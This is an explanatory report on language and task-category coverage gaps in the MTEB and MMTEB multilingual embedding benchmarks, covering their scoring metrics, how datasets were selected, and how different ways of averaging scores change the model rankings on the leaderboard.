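# Language and task coverage gaps in multilingual embedding benchmarks

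## What is an embedding benchmark, and what do its scores measure?

An embedding model turns a text into an embedding, a fixed-length list of numbers (a vector), so that software can compare texts by the distance between their vectors. An embedding benchmark is a collection of tests for such models. Each test supplies texts with known answers, such as which sentences are translations of each other or which article answers a question, and a rule for scoring how well software can find those answers using the embeddings. Muennighoff, Tazi and colleagues (2022) introduced the standard benchmark, the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB). Enevoldsen, Chung and colleagues (2025) expanded it in *MMTEB* to more than 500 tests and a far wider range of languages.

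### Comparing texts by their vectors

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Suppose a toy model produces only two numbers per text. It maps "The cat is asleep on the sofa" to (4, 3), "A kitten naps on the couch" to (3, 4) and "The bank raised its interest rate" to (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The two cat sentences have a similarity of (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96, though they share no noun, while the first sentence and the one about the bank have a similarity of (−12 + 12)/25 = 0. Real models use many more numbers per text. The embeddings in the 2022 comparison took up between 1.2 and 16.4 kilobytes per text, or roughly 300 to 4,100 numbers at four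 bytes each.

The most obvious use of embeddings is search. A search engine embeds every document once and stores the vectors, then embeds each query as it arrives and returns the nearest documents. In retrieval-augmented generation, a language model then writes an answer from the retrieved passages. Embeddings are also used to cluster documents by topic, and the conference poster by Enevoldsen and colleagues adds data curation and classification from a handful of examples. The main advantage of embeddings is that they take less computation. Matching 1,000 queries against a million documents would take a billion runs of a cross-encoder, a model that reads two texts together and scores the pair. An embedding model needs about a million runs, and nearly all of the resulting vectors can be reused for the next query.

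### Tasks, datasets and task categories

MTEB's terminology varies between sources, which can confuse newcomers. In the 2022 paper, a task is a type of test, and the benchmark has "8 embedding tasks" and 58 datasets. In the 2025 paper, a task is a single dataset with the code that scores it, and the types are called "task categories", although one passage uses the older sense. The online documentation, such as MTEB's *Available Benchmarks*, lists individual datasets under "Tasks" and gives the category as "type". MTEB's summary card for the multilingual suite uses a coarser set of types, with translation matching under semantic similarity and reranking under retrieval.

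From here on, a dataset is one test set with its own scoring rule, and a task category is a type of test, such as retrieval or clustering, that groups many datasets. A language-category pair is one language combined with one task category. A pair with no dataset is a coverage gap. For example, if no dataset exists for Welsh retrieval, nobody can test a model on that pair.

### What the model is given and how its vectors are scored

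The embedding model learns nothing during these tests. It only produces vectors, and a fixed procedure does the rest.

**Classification.** The model embeds texts with known labels, for instance Sinhala news items in five subject categories. A simple classifier, logistic regression, then learns to predict the label from the vector, using 8 to 16 examples per label. MMTEB repeats this ten times, which reduces the effect of chance in selecting the examples. The default metric is accuracy, the share of test texts that get the right label. Where some labels are much more common than others, a classifier can reach high accuracy by always predicting the most common one, so MMTEB gives priority to F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of a label's predictions that are right) and recall (the share of texts with that label that the classifier finds).

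In **multilabel classification**, a text can have several labels at once. One dataset contains European Union laws, labelled from a set of 21 legal and policy concepts. The classifier finds each vector's nearest neighbours among the training examples and copies their labels. The main metric is again accuracy, which in its usual multilabel form counts a text as correct only if the whole set of labels matches.

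**Pair classification** usually asks a yes-or-no question about two texts, such as whether two tweets are paraphrases or two support questions are duplicates. The benchmark computes the similarity of each pair and ranks the pairs from most to least similar. Average precision measures how close to the top the true pairs (those where the answer is yes) rank. At each true pair, it uses the share of pairs ranked so far that are true, and the score is the average of those shares. If there are two true pairs, in positions 1 and 3, the score is (1/1 + 2/3)/2, or 0.83.

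**Semantic textual similarity (STS)** tasks also use sentence pairs, but each pair has a human rating of how similar the sentences are instead of a yes-or-no label. The score is the Spearman correlation between the model's similarities and the human ratings, which compares only their order. It is 1 if the orders are identical, 0 if they are unrelated, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. A model that gives every pair a similarity between 0.7 and 0.9 can therefore still get a perfect score.

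In a clustering task, the model embeds a set of documents, and the k-means algorithm sorts the vectors into as many groups as there are true topics, without using the topic labels. The score is the V-measure, the harmonic mean of homogeneity (whether each group contains only one topic) and completeness (whether each topic stays in one group). It doesn't depend on how the groups are named or numbered.

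**Bitext mining** takes each sentence in one language, finds the nearest vector among a set of sentences in another, and checks whether that vector belongs to the sentence's translation. The main metric is F1. The data can come from any text that exists in two languages, such as Bible verses, court documents, or the example sentences in the Tatoeba collection.

**Retrieval.** The model gets queries and a collection of documents, and the procedure ranks the documents for each query by similarity. The metric, nDCG@10 (normalised discounted cumulative gain), looks at the first ten results and gives less credit further down:

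$$\text{DCG@10} = \sum_{i=1}^{10} \frac{rel_i}{\log_2(i+1)}$$

where $rel_i$ is the relevance of the document in position $i$. Dividing by the value for the best possible order gives a figure between 0 and 1. If a query has one relevant document, first place earns 1, third place 0.5 and eleventh place nothing. To save computing, MMTEB shrinks large collections to the 250 documents per query that a few existing systems rank highest, so most of what it discards is easy to dismiss.

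**Reranking** is retrieval from a short list of relevant and irrelevant texts supplied for each query. The metric is mean average precision, which is the average precision described above, averaged over queries.

The two remaining categories are smaller. The 2022 benchmark had one dataset for judging summaries, and MMTEB added instruction retrieval, in which each query comes with detailed conditions for what counts as relevant.

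The 2022 English results show that a model's score in one category can't stand in for its scores in the others. SimCSE-BERT-sup, which was tuned on sentence pairs, scored 79.1 on STS, close to the 80.3 of MPNet, a general-purpose model. In retrieval, SimCSE-BERT-sup scored 21.8 and MPNet scored 43.8. Even pair classification, which looks like STS with coarser labels, ranked models differently. GTR-XXL, which was tuned for retrieval, scored slightly below SimCSE-BERT-sup on STS but more than 12 points above it on pair classification. Muennighoff and colleagues found no model that led in all seven English categories. A good STS score in a language is therefore weak evidence that a model will do well at search in that language.

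### Different scales, different floors

Random guessing produces different scores on different MTEB metrics, although the scores look alike because MTEB multiplies every metric by 100. The table compares the level of random guessing with the scores Enevoldsen and colleagues reported for two models on MTEB(Indic), a suite of 23 datasets for languages of the Indian subcontinent. The models are multilingual-e5-large, which has multilingual training, and all-mpnet-base, an English model with little basis for representing text in these languages.

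| Task category | Main metric | Level of random guessing | multilingual-e5-large | all-mpnet-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | Accuracy or F1 | For accuracy, 100 divided by the number of labels | 64.7 | 45.2 |
| Pair classification | Average precision | About the percentage of true pairs | 75.1 | 52.6 |
| STS | Spearman correlation | 0 | 43.9 | −2.5 |
| Clustering | V-measure | Near 0, higher with many small groups | 25.6 | 4.0 |
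| Bitext mining | F1 | Near 0 | 77.7 | 3.7 |
| Retrieval | nDCG@10 | Near 0 in a large collection | 82.6 | 12.9 |
| Reranking | Mean average precision | Depends on the list | about 86 | about 42 |

Read naively, the last column describes a model that is mediocre at classification and hopeless at bitext mining. A good part of that contrast is the floor. MTEB's news datasets for Gujarati and Odia have three labels and the Punjabi one has two, so blind guessing gets 33 or 50 on them, whereas picking the right translation from 1,000 candidates by luck happens once in 1,000 tries. The distance between the two models is 74 points in bitext mining and under 20 in classification. (Four of the seven rows rest on a single dataset each, so the exact figures deserve little weight.)

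The floor, or the score from random guessing, also varies within a category. On an Italian dataset of court rulings with 64 subjects, guessing scores below 2. Even the same text can have different floors in different tasks. MMTEB uses one set of Wikipedia paragraphs with machine-written questions for both reranking and retrieval. In the reranking dataset, the model ranks one right paragraph and eight wrong ones, and a random order scores 31 on average. In the retrieval dataset, the right paragraph is among about 13,500, and a random order scores less than 0.1.

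Multilabel classification, which MTEB(Indic) lacks, has the lowest scores of any task type. On the main multilingual suite, the top-ranked model scored 22.9 on it and 64.9 on ordinary classification, probably in large part because a nearly correct prediction gets no credit. Such differences matter when scores are combined, as the leaderboard does with averages and a voting rule, even though no single metric is at fault.

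### From MTEB to MTEB(Multilingual)

Before 2022, developers often tested embedding models on semantic textual similarity (STS) and perhaps classification, and companies then used them for search without checking how well they did it. MTEB combined tests of the common uses in one benchmark and evaluated 33 models on 58 datasets in eight categories. Ten of the datasets were multilingual and brought the total to 112 languages, but those ten covered only bitext mining, classification and STS. Other groups later built benchmarks for Chinese, French, German, Polish and the Scandinavian languages.

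MMTEB began as an open call for more datasets. Contributors earned two points for adding a dataset and four for each new language it introduced, and those who reached ten points were invited to co-author the paper. Reviewers checked each submission and ran two small multilingual models on it. They looked again at any dataset on which the models scored close to chance, nearly perfectly, or about the same as each other.

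The full collection is too large and too uneven to serve as one test, so the organisers cut it down. They started with 550 datasets and removed those that were machine-translated, had unclear licences or were highly specialised, such as code search, which left 343. They then dropped datasets whose results they could predict from the rest and reviewed what remained, which produced MTEB(Multilingual), with 132 datasets. The card for the current version, MTEB(Multilingual, v2), lists 131 because it omits one Norwegian clustering dataset that appears in the paper. The "v2" in that name is unrelated to version 2 of the MTEB software, a rewrite that Hugging Face's *Introducing MTEB v2* (2025) announced in October 2025. The software now also covers images and, with *MVEB* (2026), video.

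Published language counts for MMTEB differ by a factor of four. One version of the abstract gives "250+ languages", while the version in the conference proceedings of *MMTEB* gives "1,000+", as does the MTEB software's introduction. Both counts are correct, because the collection contains 1,051 language codes but only about 250 remain when bitext mining is excluded. A single bitext dataset of Bible verses covers 829 languages. For most of the languages in the larger count, MMTEB can test only whether a model matches translations.

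### Who relies on the leaderboard

MTEB publishes its results on a public leaderboard, which supported more than 300 models by 2025. According to *Maintaining MTEB* (Chung, Kerboua and colleagues, 2025), businesses and other users consult it to choose a model, for example for a search engine or a retrieval-augmented chatbot, and researchers use it to see whether a new method improves on the old ones. A company's choice of model is expensive to reverse, because switching to another means embedding all its documents again.

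Anyone can submit results with a working implementation of the model, and maintainers and other contributors review them in public. The leaderboard used to rely on developers' own figures. When the maintainers tried to reproduce these, they found that many models depend on details such as the word "query:" in front of each search query. The BGE family of models scored far worse until the software could add such prefixes. A score therefore applies to a model only with the prompts and settings used in the test, and a user who leaves them out may not get the performance shown on the leaderboard.

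Scores also depend on training data, because a model trained on a dataset's training portion will tend to do better on its test portion, whatever its general quality. The leaderboard therefore shows a zero-shot score, $z = 1 - n_{\text{train}}/n_{\text{total}}$, the share of a benchmark's datasets on which the model did not train. For e5-mistral-7b-instruct on the newer English suite, it is 95%. At first the leaderboard hid every model whose zero-shot score was known to be below 100% but kept those with undisclosed training data. Users objected that this punished developers for being honest, and Chung and colleagues replaced the filter with a more gradual one.

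## Which languages and task types are under-represented, and why?

Of the 1,037 languages covered by the MTEB(Multilingual) leaderboard as of 26 December 2025, 798 (77%) had only one dataset, usually for bitext mining (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026, *On the Robustness of Multilingual Text Embedding Rankings*). The dataset of Bible verses covers 829 languages, so it is probably the only dataset for most of those 798.

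These counts set a minimum for the number of coverage gaps. With nine task categories, 1,037 languages make 9,333 language-category pairs. Each of the 798 languages with one dataset has eight empty categories, which makes 6,384 gaps. Even if the other 239 languages had datasets in every category, 68% of all pairs would still be gaps.

Many of those gaps do no harm. Old English, for example, is included in Tatoeba, one of the bitext datasets, but there is little demand for Old English search. Gaps matter when people use embeddings in a language, or would like to, but cannot check how well they work. Some of the world's largest languages have such gaps.

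### Gaps in the best-covered languages

The table lists the ten languages with the most datasets in the December 2025 snapshot. A multilingual dataset counts once for every language in it.

| Language | Bitext mining | Classification | Clustering | Retrieval | Reranking | STS | Pair classification | Multilabel classification | Instruction retrieval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
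| English | 10 | 10 | 9 | 16 | 2 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 3 | 67 |
| French | 6 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 25 |
| German | 5 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 23 |
| Hindi | 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Spanish | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 17 |
| Italian | 4 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Russian | 5 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 16 |
| Danish | 5 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
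| Swedish | 4 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 15 |
| Bengali | 6 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 14 |

(The published total for Hindi is 19, but its row adds up to 20.)

English appears in about half of the suite's 131 datasets, more than two and a half times as many as French. Sixteen of the 90 combinations of language and task type have no datasets. Nine of those are in instruction retrieval, which only English has. Spanish has no reranking dataset, Swedish has no STS, and Danish has neither STS nor pair classification. Hindi lacks multilabel classification, and Bengali lacks both multilabel and pair classification.

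Another 27 cells contain a single dataset. Nearly half of the cells therefore offer at most one dataset for comparing models, even though the table includes only the ten best-covered of more than a thousand languages. For example, English has nine clustering datasets, while German, Hindi, Spanish, Italian, Russian and Bengali have one each.

### Speaker numbers explain little of the pattern

The ten languages with the most datasets in MTEB include Danish, which has about six million speakers, but not Portuguese, which has well over 200 million. Mandarin, Arabic and Japanese are also outside the top ten. For Mandarin and Arabic, this is partly because MTEB splits Chinese datasets between two language codes and Arabic datasets among several, which lowers the count for each code.

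Coverage is similarly uneven in the full MMTEB collection, from which the organisers chose the suite. Enevoldsen and colleagues (2025) count seven datasets for Faroese, which has some 70,000 speakers, and six for Bhojpuri, which has around 50 million. The collection also has no Welsh retrieval dataset, so the previous section's example of a coverage gap is real.

Differences are just as large within one language family. *Dataset Scarcity Limits Robust Evaluation of Multilingual Embedding Models* (Gjorgjevikj, Koroušić Seljak and Eftimov, 2026) uses the same snapshot to examine 12 Slavic languages, leaving out any with only one dataset. It covers eight categories, all those in the table above except instruction retrieval.

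| Categories with at least one dataset | Languages |
|---|---|
| 8 of 8 (100%) | Russian |
| 7 of 8 (87.5%) | Polish, Czech, Bulgarian |
| 5 of 8 (62.5%) | Slovenian, Slovak |
| 4 of 8 (50%) | Serbian, Croatian, Macedonian |
| 3 of 8 (37.5%) | Ukrainian |
| 2 of 8 (25%) | Bosnian, Belarusian |

Of the 96 pairs, 38 are gaps. Ukrainian has tens of millions of speakers and covers three categories, while Slovenian has about two million and covers five. Polish, Czech and Bulgarian have high coverage, but only one dataset in many of the categories they cover. Most of the languages have three to five datasets for bitext mining, but almost no Slavic language apart from Russian and Polish has any for STS.

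Institutions and individual projects seem to explain coverage better than speaker numbers do. Multilabel classification is the clearest case. Among the hundred best-covered languages in the full collection, the only ones with a multilabel dataset are Russian and official languages of the European Union. The EU publishes its laws in all its official languages, and one dataset consists of those laws with their subject labels. As a result, Maltese has multilabel data with about half a million speakers, while Hindi has none.

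A determined group can quickly improve a language's coverage, as happened with Russian. Enevoldsen and colleagues point out that Russian has about 258 million speakers but was almost absent from the original MTEB. Contributors then built a Russian benchmark of 18 datasets in seven categories, cleaning and reformatting existing data where necessary. Much of the Danish and Swedish coverage probably comes from an earlier Scandinavian benchmark, whose lead researcher later led MMTEB.

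Some gaps depend on which languages a single dataset includes. MMTEB's set of Wikipedia paragraphs with machine-written questions covers 16 languages, including Danish, Bengali and Serbian but not Spanish or Polish. It is presumably the only reranking dataset in the table for German, Hindi, Italian, Danish, Swedish and Bengali.

### African and Southeast Asian languages

Counting by task category can hide gaps in subject matter. *AfriMTEB and AfriE5* (Uemura, Zhang and Adelani, 2025) divides the categories into narrower types of test and counts how many African languages MMTEB included in each.

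| Type of test | African languages in MMTEB |
|---|---|
| Bitext mining | 59 |
| Clustering | 58 |
| Retrieval | 31 |
| News topics | 16 |
| Sentiment | 11 |
| Semantic relatedness | 7 |
| Intent (what a user's request is for) | 3 |
| Inference (whether one sentence follows from another) | 1 |
| Hate speech | 0 |
| Emotion | 0 |
| General topics | 0 |
| Language identification | 0 |
| Scenario (the general subject of a request) | 0 |
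| Reranking | 0 |

Most of these tests are forms of classification, a category in which African languages do have datasets. A company that wants to analyse customer reviews in Hausa can look up relevant scores. If it wants to detect hate speech in Hausa, it can't, although a table of categories would show Hausa classification as covered in both cases. (The paper's text also lists intent among the types with no African languages, which contradicts the three in its own table.)

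*SEA-BED* (Ponwitayarat, Limkonchotiwat et al., 2025) found that only 22 of MMTEB's 270 datasets (8%) involved Southeast Asian languages. The paper gives the number of those languages as nine in one place and ten in another. For these languages, MMTEB had no academic or medical texts, and the task types it lacked included toxic language detection and language identification.

The figure of 22 is only approximate, at least for the full collection. Enevoldsen and colleagues count 21 datasets each for Indonesian and Thai, but the two languages' counts differ by category, so together they must have at least 24 datasets even if they share as many as possible. The counts also vary widely within the region, with 18 datasets for Vietnamese, nine for Burmese and eight for Khmer. Burmese has no datasets for STS, reranking, pair classification or multilabel classification.

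### The same pattern in other language technology

Other multilingual benchmarks have coverage gaps too. *The State and Fate of Multilingual, Contextual Evaluation in the NLP World* (Uppadhyay, Beniwal and colleagues, 2026) surveys 51 multilingual benchmarks containing 242 datasets in 219 languages, and calls the coverage "wide but thin". The survey covers language technology evaluation in general, and embedding and retrieval tests together make up only one of its 15 task categories, so its figures don't describe MTEB.

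Among languages grouped by the amount of data available for them, the ten in the top group had tests in a median of 14 categories. The 160 in the bottom three groups typically had tests in one to three. In the lowest group, translation made up 29% of the evaluations, and classification, including sentiment, made up another 25%. MTEB is similarly biased towards bitext mining and classification in languages with little data.

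MTEB has more languages with at least two datasets than the benchmarks surveyed by Uppadhyay and colleagues (239 versus 171), but a larger share of its languages have only one (77% versus 22%). The 22% comes from the survey's count of 48 such languages out of 219, although Uppadhyay and colleagues report the share as 36% or 37%, which doesn't match that count. MTEB's share is higher mainly because it includes hundreds of additional languages through bitext mining, and a benchmark could lower its share simply by deleting such languages.

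### Why some tests are scarce

Enevoldsen and colleagues, who organised MMTEB, list as a limitation that the distribution of its datasets is "skewed toward high-resource languages", meaning those with plenty of digital text and labelled data. They add that other languages are better represented in certain categories, such as bitext mining and classification, and they ask future contributors to fill the gaps.

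Coverage differs between task types partly because some take much more work to label than others. Bitext mining needs only a text in two languages with its sentences aligned, because the translations themselves serve as labels. Classification data often take almost as little work, since a customer's star rating can serve as a sentiment label and a newspaper's section as a topic label. Clustering can use Wikipedia's main topics, which is how MMTEB gained clustering data for languages as small as Manx and Walloon.

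STS has no such shortcut, because people who know the language have to rate how similar pairs of sentences are. Retrieval falls in between. A headline can serve as a query and its article as the relevant document, but realistic queries with judgements of many documents take a lot of work. The full collection reflects these differences in effort. Of its hundred best-covered languages, all but one (an entry for programming code) have bitext data and nearly all have clustering data, but only about a third have an STS dataset.

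Benchmark organisers don't know about some of the datasets that already exist. Uemura and colleagues attribute coverage gaps both to a lack of data and to the difficulty of finding benchmarks that communities have built. Of the 169 datasets in SEA-BED, which covers Southeast Asian languages, 147 weren't in MMTEB. The SEA-BED researchers created only 11 of those 147. The other 136 already existed in some form, so much of the apparent shortage in Southeast Asia seems to have resulted from a failure to collect existing datasets.

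MMTEB accepted datasets with unclear licences into its full collection but removed them when choosing its multilingual suite. This filter and the ones for machine translation and specialised subjects removed 207 datasets in total, but Enevoldsen and colleagues don't give separate counts, so the effect of licences alone is unknown. Removing a dataset matters most for languages that have few, since there may be no replacement.

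Computing requirements add to the problem, because communities that lack data often lack hardware too, a combination researchers call the "low-resource double bind". Running the original English benchmark could take two days on one A100, a data-centre graphics processor, even for a moderately large model. MMTEB reduced the computation needed by using smaller samples and storing embeddings for reuse. In one bitext dataset, the same English sentences appear in hundreds of language pairs, and the old software embedded them again each time. Reusing the vectors cut the number of English sentences to embed from 410,000 to 1,012. Wide language coverage therefore takes much less computation for bitext mining than for retrieval, where every language needs its own collection of documents.

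MMTEB's points system for contributors may also have affected coverage, because it rewarded adding new languages more than filling in missing task categories. A dataset that brought in a new language was worth at least six points, while an STS dataset for a language already in MMTEB was worth two, even if it was that language's first STS dataset.

### Several datasets from one translation corpus

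Much of the coverage outside bitext mining derives from one dataset, FLORES. It contains English sentences from Wikimedia sites that professional translators translated into about 200 languages, originally to test machine translation. Because every sentence exists in every language, researchers can label the English version once and apply the labels to all the translations.

SIB-200 takes topic labels that annotators assigned to English sentences from FLORES, such as travel, health or sports, and applies them to the same sentences in other languages. Belebele is a reading-comprehension test in 122 language variants, with multiple-choice questions about short FLORES passages. MTEB turns it into a retrieval dataset by using the questions as queries and the passages as documents. FLORES itself serves as a bitext mining dataset, and SIB-200 supplies classification and clustering datasets, so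 one set of translated sentences provides data in four task categories.

The African counts are uneven because some task types draw on the FLORES family. Bitext mining, clustering and retrieval all do, and they include 59, 58 and 31 African languages. Outside that family, the highest count is 16. Ukrainian also relies on the family for clustering and retrieval. The full collection has one Ukrainian dataset for each, and these must be SIB-200 and Belebele, since both include Ukrainian.

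Larger languages also depend on the same source. German, Spanish and Hindi each have only one clustering dataset in the multilingual suite, which must be the clustering version of SIB-200 because the suite includes it and it covers all three languages. A model's clustering score for German therefore depends on how well it sorts single sentences that people translated from English, even though plenty of original German text exists.

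For a language that relies on this family, scores in three categories provide less independent evidence than they seem to, because the sentences come from the same English articles and the translations from the same project. Poor translations into that language can lower all three scores. The datasets still test different abilities, since a model can be good at matching a sentence to its translation but bad at recognising its topic, or the reverse.

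Enevoldsen and colleagues warn that labels carried over from English may favour English, or models whose training included translated text. Another shared risk is that the test data may appear in a model's training data. According to Uppadhyay and colleagues, earlier studies found signs that all seven language models they checked had been trained on FLORES. Uppadhyay and colleagues' own method, which compares a model's performance on the original items and on paraphrases, flagged only 1.2% of model-language combinations. This evidence is mixed and concerns language models in general, but an embedding model trained on FLORES could gain an advantage in several categories at once.

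### How MMTEB went from 550 datasets to 132

The organisers' choices also affected which gaps remain in the multilingual suite. After filters cut the collection from 550 datasets to 343, the organisers used the scores of 12 embedding models to find and remove the most predictable datasets.

The procedure works as follows. Take one dataset, $t$, and set aside one model. Fit a linear regression that predicts the remaining models' scores on $t$ from their scores on all the other datasets. Use it to predict the score of the model that was set aside, and repeat until every model has a predicted score, $\hat{s}_t$, to compare with its real score, $s_t$. After doing this for every dataset, find the most predictable one:

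$$t^* = \arg\max_t \; \rho(\hat{s}_t, s_t)$$

where $\rho$ is the Spearman correlation. Remove that dataset and start again with those that are left. The process ends when the highest correlation falls below 0.8 or when the rules allow no more removals.

Two rules protected datasets from removal. The first kept any dataset whose loss would leave a language with no dataset in that task category. The second kept datasets for which the mean squared error between predicted and actual scores exceeded 0.5 standard deviations. The second rule was included because a regression can rank models correctly but predict their scores poorly, and because the organisers wanted to avoid ending up with too many easy datasets.

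The rule about a language's last dataset strongly favours datasets that cover many languages. The Bible dataset is the only one for hundreds of languages, so the procedure could never remove it, however predictable its results were. It could remove a French news dataset as long as French had another dataset in the same category. Because the rule protected only the last dataset, the procedure could also remove two of a language's three clustering datasets if their results were similar. This is why some cells in the table of ten languages have a single dataset.

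Finally, speakers of the languages reviewed the selection where possible and replaced some datasets with better ones. The automatic procedure had left 131 datasets, according to the paper's text, and the final suite had 132. The organisers built regional suites in much the same way, starting with 420 datasets for Europe and 55 for Indic languages, although many of the European datasets are in English.

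Selecting datasets for the suite reduced the imbalance between languages. The full collection has 303 English datasets and 58 German ones, a ratio of about five to one. In the December 2025 snapshot of the suite, that ratio was about three to one. Selection kept 15 of the 23 Danish datasets but fewer than a quarter of the English ones.

Still, some languages lost whole task categories. Spanish has two reranking datasets in the full collection but none in the suite, and Bengali lost its only pair classification dataset. Serbian, Croatian, Ukrainian, Bosnian and Belarusian each cover one fewer category in the suite. The protective rule applied only to the automatic stage, so the filters or the manual review must have removed these datasets.

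Four of the six zeros in the African table, those for general topics, language identification, scenario and reranking, probably reflect gaps in the suite rather than in MTEB's full collection. Uemura and colleagues filled these rows at least partly with datasets already in MTEB, which includes reranking data for Swahili and Yoruba, for instance. For hate speech and emotion, they had to add datasets from outside MTEB, each covering 14 African languages.

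## How does an uneven mix of datasets change which model ranks first?

The MTEB leaderboard summarizes each model's results in three ways: an average over datasets, an average over task categories, and a vote count that decides the model's rank. These can put different models first. Babakhin, Osmulski and colleagues (2025) report in *Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B* that their NVIDIA model had the most votes on the multilingual leaderboard as of 21 October 2025. Qwen3-Embedding-8B ranked third but had higher averages over both datasets and task categories. Gjorgjevikj and colleagues also note that ranks on this leaderboard depend heavily on how the scores are combined.

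The mix of datasets determines how much each task category and language counts in the ranking. MTEB(Multilingual), for example, has 43 classification datasets but only six for reranking.

### Three ways to combine scores

Let $s_{t,m}$ be the score of model $m$ on dataset $t$, and let $T$ be the number of datasets. The dataset mean, which the leaderboard labels "Mean (Task)", is

$$D(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} s_{t,m}$$

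Every dataset has the same weight, $1/T$, so a category counts for more if it has more datasets.

The category mean, or "Mean (TaskType)", first averages the scores within each category and then averages the results. With $K$ categories and $n_c$ datasets in category $c$, it is

$$C(m) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\frac{1}{n_c}\sum_{t \in c} s_{t,m}$$

Every category now has the same weight, $1/K$, but each dataset has a weight of $1/(K n_c)$, so a dataset counts for more when its category contains fewer datasets.

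The Borda count ignores the size of the scores and uses only their order. On each dataset, a model gets one point for every model it beats and half a point for every tie:

$$B(m) = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\;\sum_{m' \neq m}\left(\mathbf{1}[s_{t,m} > s_{t,m'}] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[s_{t,m} = s_{t,m'}]\right)$$

Here $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. Every dataset contributes the same number of points, so classification accounts for about a third of the total. The Borda count therefore has the same bias towards categories with more datasets as the dataset mean.

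### The weight of a category

The table shows the weights in the current version of the suite, which has 131 datasets in nine categories. The English-only counts are based on the descriptions on MTEB's summary card.

| Task category | Datasets | English only | Share of dataset mean | Share of category mean | Weight of one dataset in category mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 43 | 5 | 32.8% | 11.1% | 0.26% |
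| Retrieval | 18 | 11 | 13.7% | 11.1% | 0.62% |
| Clustering | 16 | 7 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0.69% |
| STS | 16 | 6 | 12.2% | 11.1% | 0.69% |
| Bitext mining | 13 | 0 | 9.9% | 11.1% | 0.85% |
| Pair classification | 11 | 2 | 8.4% | 11.1% | 1.01% |
| Reranking | 6 | 1 | 4.6% | 11.1% | 1.85% |
| Multilabel classification | 5 | 0 | 3.8% | 11.1% | 2.22% |
| Instruction retrieval | 3 | 3 | 2.3% | 11.1% | 3.70% |

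In the category mean, a reranking dataset counts about seven times as much as a classification dataset, and an instruction retrieval dataset counts 14 times as much as a classification dataset. The three instruction retrieval datasets, which make up a ninth of this multilingual score, are all in English. The 35 English-only datasets make up 27% of the dataset mean and 32% of the category mean. Weighting the categories equally makes the balance between languages slightly worse, because English-only datasets are common in some of the smaller categories and rare in classification.

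Enevoldsen and colleagues left instruction retrieval out of the category mean in their 2025 results table because few models supported it. The leaderboard now includes it, which lowered the category mean of multilingual-e5-large-instruct from 62.1 to 55.08 without any change to the model. Its scores in the other eight categories are almost the same in both tables, but it scored −0.40 in instruction retrieval. (The metric can be negative because it measures whether search results change in the right direction when the instructions change.) Category means from the two periods are therefore not comparable.

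The extra category can also change the order of models. In the October 2025 snapshot, embeddinggemma-300m had a category mean of 54.31, ahead of Linq-Embed-Mistral at 54.14 and SFR-Embedding-Mistral at 53.92. Without instruction retrieval, which consists of three English datasets, their means would have been 60.40, 60.79 and 60.64, putting embeddinggemma-300m last of the three.

Whether its successor counts as an improvement depends on the choice of average. In *EmbeddingGemma 2*, Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues (2026) report a rise in the dataset mean from 61.15 to 61.36, but the category mean fell from 54.31 to 53.82. They attribute the improvement on multilingual text to bitext mining and classification. Those two categories contain 43% of the datasets but account for 22% of the category mean. Scores in the other seven categories must therefore have fallen on average.

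Equal weights also don't give categories equal influence on the ranking, because models' scores are more spread out in some categories than in others. Among the top ten models in October 2025, bitext mining scores ranged from 64.4 to 81.7, while pair classification scores ranged only from 80.3 to 86.4. Bitext mining can therefore raise or lower a model's average almost three times as much as pair classification, even when both categories have a weight of one ninth.

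### The weight of a language

The leaderboard uses one score per dataset, so the results for the languages in a multilingual dataset have to be combined first. Suppose that this is done with a plain average. If $L_t$ is the number of languages in dataset $t$, and $s_{t,l,m}$ is the model's score on the part in language $l$, the dataset mean becomes

$$D(m) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{1}{L_t}\sum_{l \in t} s_{t,l,m}$$

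Each score in language $l$ is multiplied by $1/(T L_t)$. Adding up these factors for all the datasets that include the language gives its total weight:

$$w(l) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t\,:\,l \in t}\frac{1}{L_t}$$

The weights of all languages add up to 1. A task with no datasets in a language, such as reranking in Spanish, adds nothing to that language's weight, so doing it badly doesn't lower a model's score.

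A language that shares its only dataset with 199 other languages has 1/200 of the weight of a language with a dataset to itself. The table gives some examples for $T = 131$.

| Where the language appears | Weight in dataset mean |
|---|---|
| One dataset of its own | 0.76% |
| FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele | 0.014% |
| One dataset with 200 languages | 0.0038% |
| Only the Bible dataset, with 829 languages | 0.0009% |

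Appearing in more datasets adds little to a language's weight if each dataset covers many languages. A language in FLORES, SIB-200 and Belebele is covered in three task categories but has only about a 55th of the weight of a language with one dataset of its own. Faroese has a weight of at least 0.76% because it has its own STS dataset, while Ukrainian gets 0.01% from SIB-200 clustering and Belebele retrieval combined.

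If the Bible dataset covers all 798 languages that had only one dataset in December 2025, those languages have a combined weight of 0.73%, less than that of one dataset of Slovak film reviews. A model could drop from a perfect score to zero in all 798 languages, and its mean score across datasets would fall by less than one point. Developers who want a higher rank therefore have little reason to improve their models in these languages.

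Bitext mining complicates the formula because each score belongs to a pair of languages. For instance, every pair in the Tatoeba dataset includes English, so splitting each pair's weight equally between its two languages would give English half the dataset's weight.

Under the Borda count, a language affects the final ranking only if it changes the order of models on a dataset. One language among 829 can do that only when two models are nearly tied.

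### When the Borda count and the averages disagree

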